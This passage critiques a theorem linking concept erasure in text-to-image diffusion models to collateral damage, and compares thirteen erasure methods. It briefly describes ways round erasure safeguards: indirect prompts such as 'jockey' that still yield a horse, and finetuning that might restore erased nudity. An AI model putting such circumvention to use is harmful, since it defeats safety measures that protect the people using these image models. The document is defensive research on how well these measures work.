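3. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the target's region. The proof infers that at least a share κ of non-target prompts produce activations in this overlap.
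4. Erasure moves each of those activations by at least $\Delta$, so the average movement over all non-target prompts is at least $\kappa\Delta$.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from smoothness alone, so they do not need the minimum-displacement assumption. However, the region as defined also includes prompts that produce the target only some of the time, which require less movement. The more serious problems are in steps 3 and 4.

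#### A share of volume is not a share of prompts

κ is a share of volume, but step 3 needs the share of non-target prompts that land in the overlap. The appendix connects the two with an extra regularity assumption, which it says holds when prompts spread roughly evenly over each concept's region. An even spread isn't enough.

Suppose the model can generate 100 concepts besides "horse", all with regions of the same size. The region for "donkey" covers 80% of the region for "horse", and the other 99 don't overlap the horse region at all. Then κ is 0.8. If prompts are spread evenly, 80% of donkey prompts fall in the overlap, but only 1% of non-target prompts are about donkeys, so 0.8% of all non-target prompts fall there. The theorem's minimum disturbance is therefore a hundred times too high.

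Averaging only over neighbours would reduce this error but not remove it. On average, each of the seven neighbours of "horse" covers about half of the horse samples. If their regions were equally large and prompts were spread evenly, about half of the neighbour prompts would fall in the overlap, a share well below the κ̂ of 0.81.

#### Does a donkey have to move?

Step 4 applies the minimum movement even to activations that are only near the target's region. The definition of κ enlarges every region by a distance ρ, so a donkey prompt can count as part of the overlap even if it never produces a horse. The proof appeals to continuity to cover these prompts, but continuity doesn't guarantee the same minimum movement across the whole distance ρ.

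The smoothness assumption implies only that a prompt must move by at least

$$\frac{g(\theta^*,p)-\varepsilon}{L}$$

and only when this number is positive. If a donkey prompt never produced a horse, $g(\theta^*,p)$ is zero and the model can meet the erasure requirement without moving it at all. And if a donkey prompt had exactly the same activation as a prompt that always produces a horse, smoothness would require the donkey prompt to produce a horse every time too.

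The assumptions therefore require the model's response to change only for prompts that already produce the target. Erasing "horse" has to change the response to "a mare in a field", for example, because a mare is a horse. The researchers could instead assume that erasure changes every response near the target's region, but then they would be assuming the damage to true neighbours rather than showing it.

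Moving an activation also doesn't necessarily damage the related concept. Smoothness limits how much the probability can change for a given movement but sets no minimum, so an activation could move a long way while the model still draws a good donkey.

#### Does the measured movement support the bound?

The researchers measured how far STEREO moved the activations of neighbouring concepts. The average distance was 75.9 for castle's neighbours and between 233 and 257 for those of the four animals. They treated the bound as an equality, substituted κ̂ and each distance, and solved for $L$. The five values of $L$ lay between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which they take as evidence that STEREO operates at the bound.

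This isn't an independent test, because each $L$ comes from the same measurement it is supposed to explain. A nearly constant $L$ only means movement was roughly proportional to κ̂. The four animals have similar values of κ̂, so the pattern depends mostly on castle. The pattern also holds only for STEREO, since $L$ varied by 24% to 57% for the other four finetuning methods.

A separate estimate of $L$, from pairs of different prompts in the original model, was 0.174, about 50 times larger. The two estimates used different layers, and only the larger one averaged activations over the image, so they aren't directly comparable. Step 2 also needs a comparison of the same prompt before and after erasure, which the separate estimate doesn't provide.

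Erasure tends to disturb related concepts more than unrelated ones. TRUST, a method that finetunes neurons associated with the target, moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses (the target), 8.8 for related animals, and 3.1 for castles and cars. All six methods in this test moved the related animals at least as much as the unrelated concepts.

### Thirteen methods compared

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* also compares thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. For each image, CLIP chose the best match from 65 concept names. Neighbour preservation is each neighbour's accuracy after erasure divided by its accuracy before, averaged over the neighbours. The researchers used the same calculation for unrelated controls, such as cacti and jellyfish.

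They also wrote indirect prompts, which use words that often accompany the target in captions but don't name it. For "horse", these included "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack". The table gives averages over the five targets for ten of the methods, in percent.

| Method | Target absent, direct prompts | Target present, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
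| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbours. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% on erasure and 76.4% on neighbours. STEREO's published average is 99.8%, but its results for the separate targets average 98.5%. This discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison.

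SEOT changes the text embedding at generation time without changing the model's weights. It preserved related concepts well, but horses still appeared in 38.5% of images from indirect prompts, compared with 75.5% for the original model. Removing the name isn't enough, because a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack still strongly implies a horse. These rates are averages, whereas the theorem's ε is a limit for every prompt, so the rates for the worst prompts would be higher.

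The indirect test can also give odd results. In an additional test, indirect prompts produced butterflies in 12.2% of images from the original model and 37.3% of images from a model that had butterflies erased with EraseDiff.

#### Does more overlap mean more damage?

With STEREO, neighbour preservation fell steadily as κ̂ rose, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. The table compares this with two other methods and gives a rough count of how many of each target's neighbours are kinds of the target.

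| Target | κ̂ | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% |

All the neighbours of "dog" were dogs, so STEREO's 1.8% arguably reflects successful erasure more than collateral damage. The share of neighbours that are kinds of the target increases with κ̂, so that share could explain much of the pattern. The results for cats are better evidence of collateral damage, because four of the five neighbours were wild cats such as tigers and cheetahs.

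ESD doesn't follow the pattern. It preserved the neighbours of "dog" best and those of "bear" worst, although "dog" had the highest κ̂. This may be because it erased bears much more thoroughly, suppressing them in 94.5% of images from direct prompts, compared with 75% for dogs.

Much of STEREO's damage was also avoidable. AdvUnlearn suppressed bears in 99.0% of images from direct prompts, and STEREO did so in 99.5%. With either method, bears appeared in at most 2% of images from indirect prompts. But AdvUnlearn preserved 67.4% of the accuracy on neighbours, compared with 13.8% for STEREO.

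Overlap may still make it harder to erase a target while preserving its neighbours. In the results for separate targets, only three combinations of method and target scored above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbours: SEOT on castles, AdvUnlearn on castles, and ESD on snakes. Castles and snakes were the two targets with the lowest κ̂.

Five additional targets, tested with four methods, showed a weaker trend. Average neighbour preservation fell from 65.0% for snakes (κ̂ = 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (κ̂ = 0.83). But the strength of erasure varied a lot. ESD suppressed snakes in 97.9% of images from direct prompts but trees in only 39.7%.

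When ESD erased cats from SDXL, the model kept 90.9% of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts. It kept 85.0% when the target was castles, which have a higher κ̂, and 77.1% when it was dogs, which have the highest. Dogs were the least thoroughly erased of the three, so stronger erasure can't explain the greater damage to their neighbours, but three targets are too few to establish a trend.

### Would the damage slow relearning?

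The theorem concerns damage at the time of erasure and doesn't cover later finetuning. The thirteen-method comparison didn't include finetuning either, and its targets were all objects, animals or plants rather than harmful content. The CARE study did erase nudity, but its attacks changed only the prompts, leaving the weights alone.

Damaging "person" might not delay an attacker much, because finetuning on pictures of nude people would probably restore both "person" and nudity, as it restored "woman" after meta-unlearning. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues' language models learned biology only slightly more slowly when they had never learned the related subjects.

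STEREO and ReCARE would make a useful comparison for nudity because they use the same search for embeddings, but ReCARE leaves "person" much more intact. Researchers could match the two erased models' starting loss on nudity, finetune both on the same explicit pictures, and track how quickly nudity and ordinary pictures of people return. If intact related concepts speed up relearning, nudity should return sooner in the ReCARE model.
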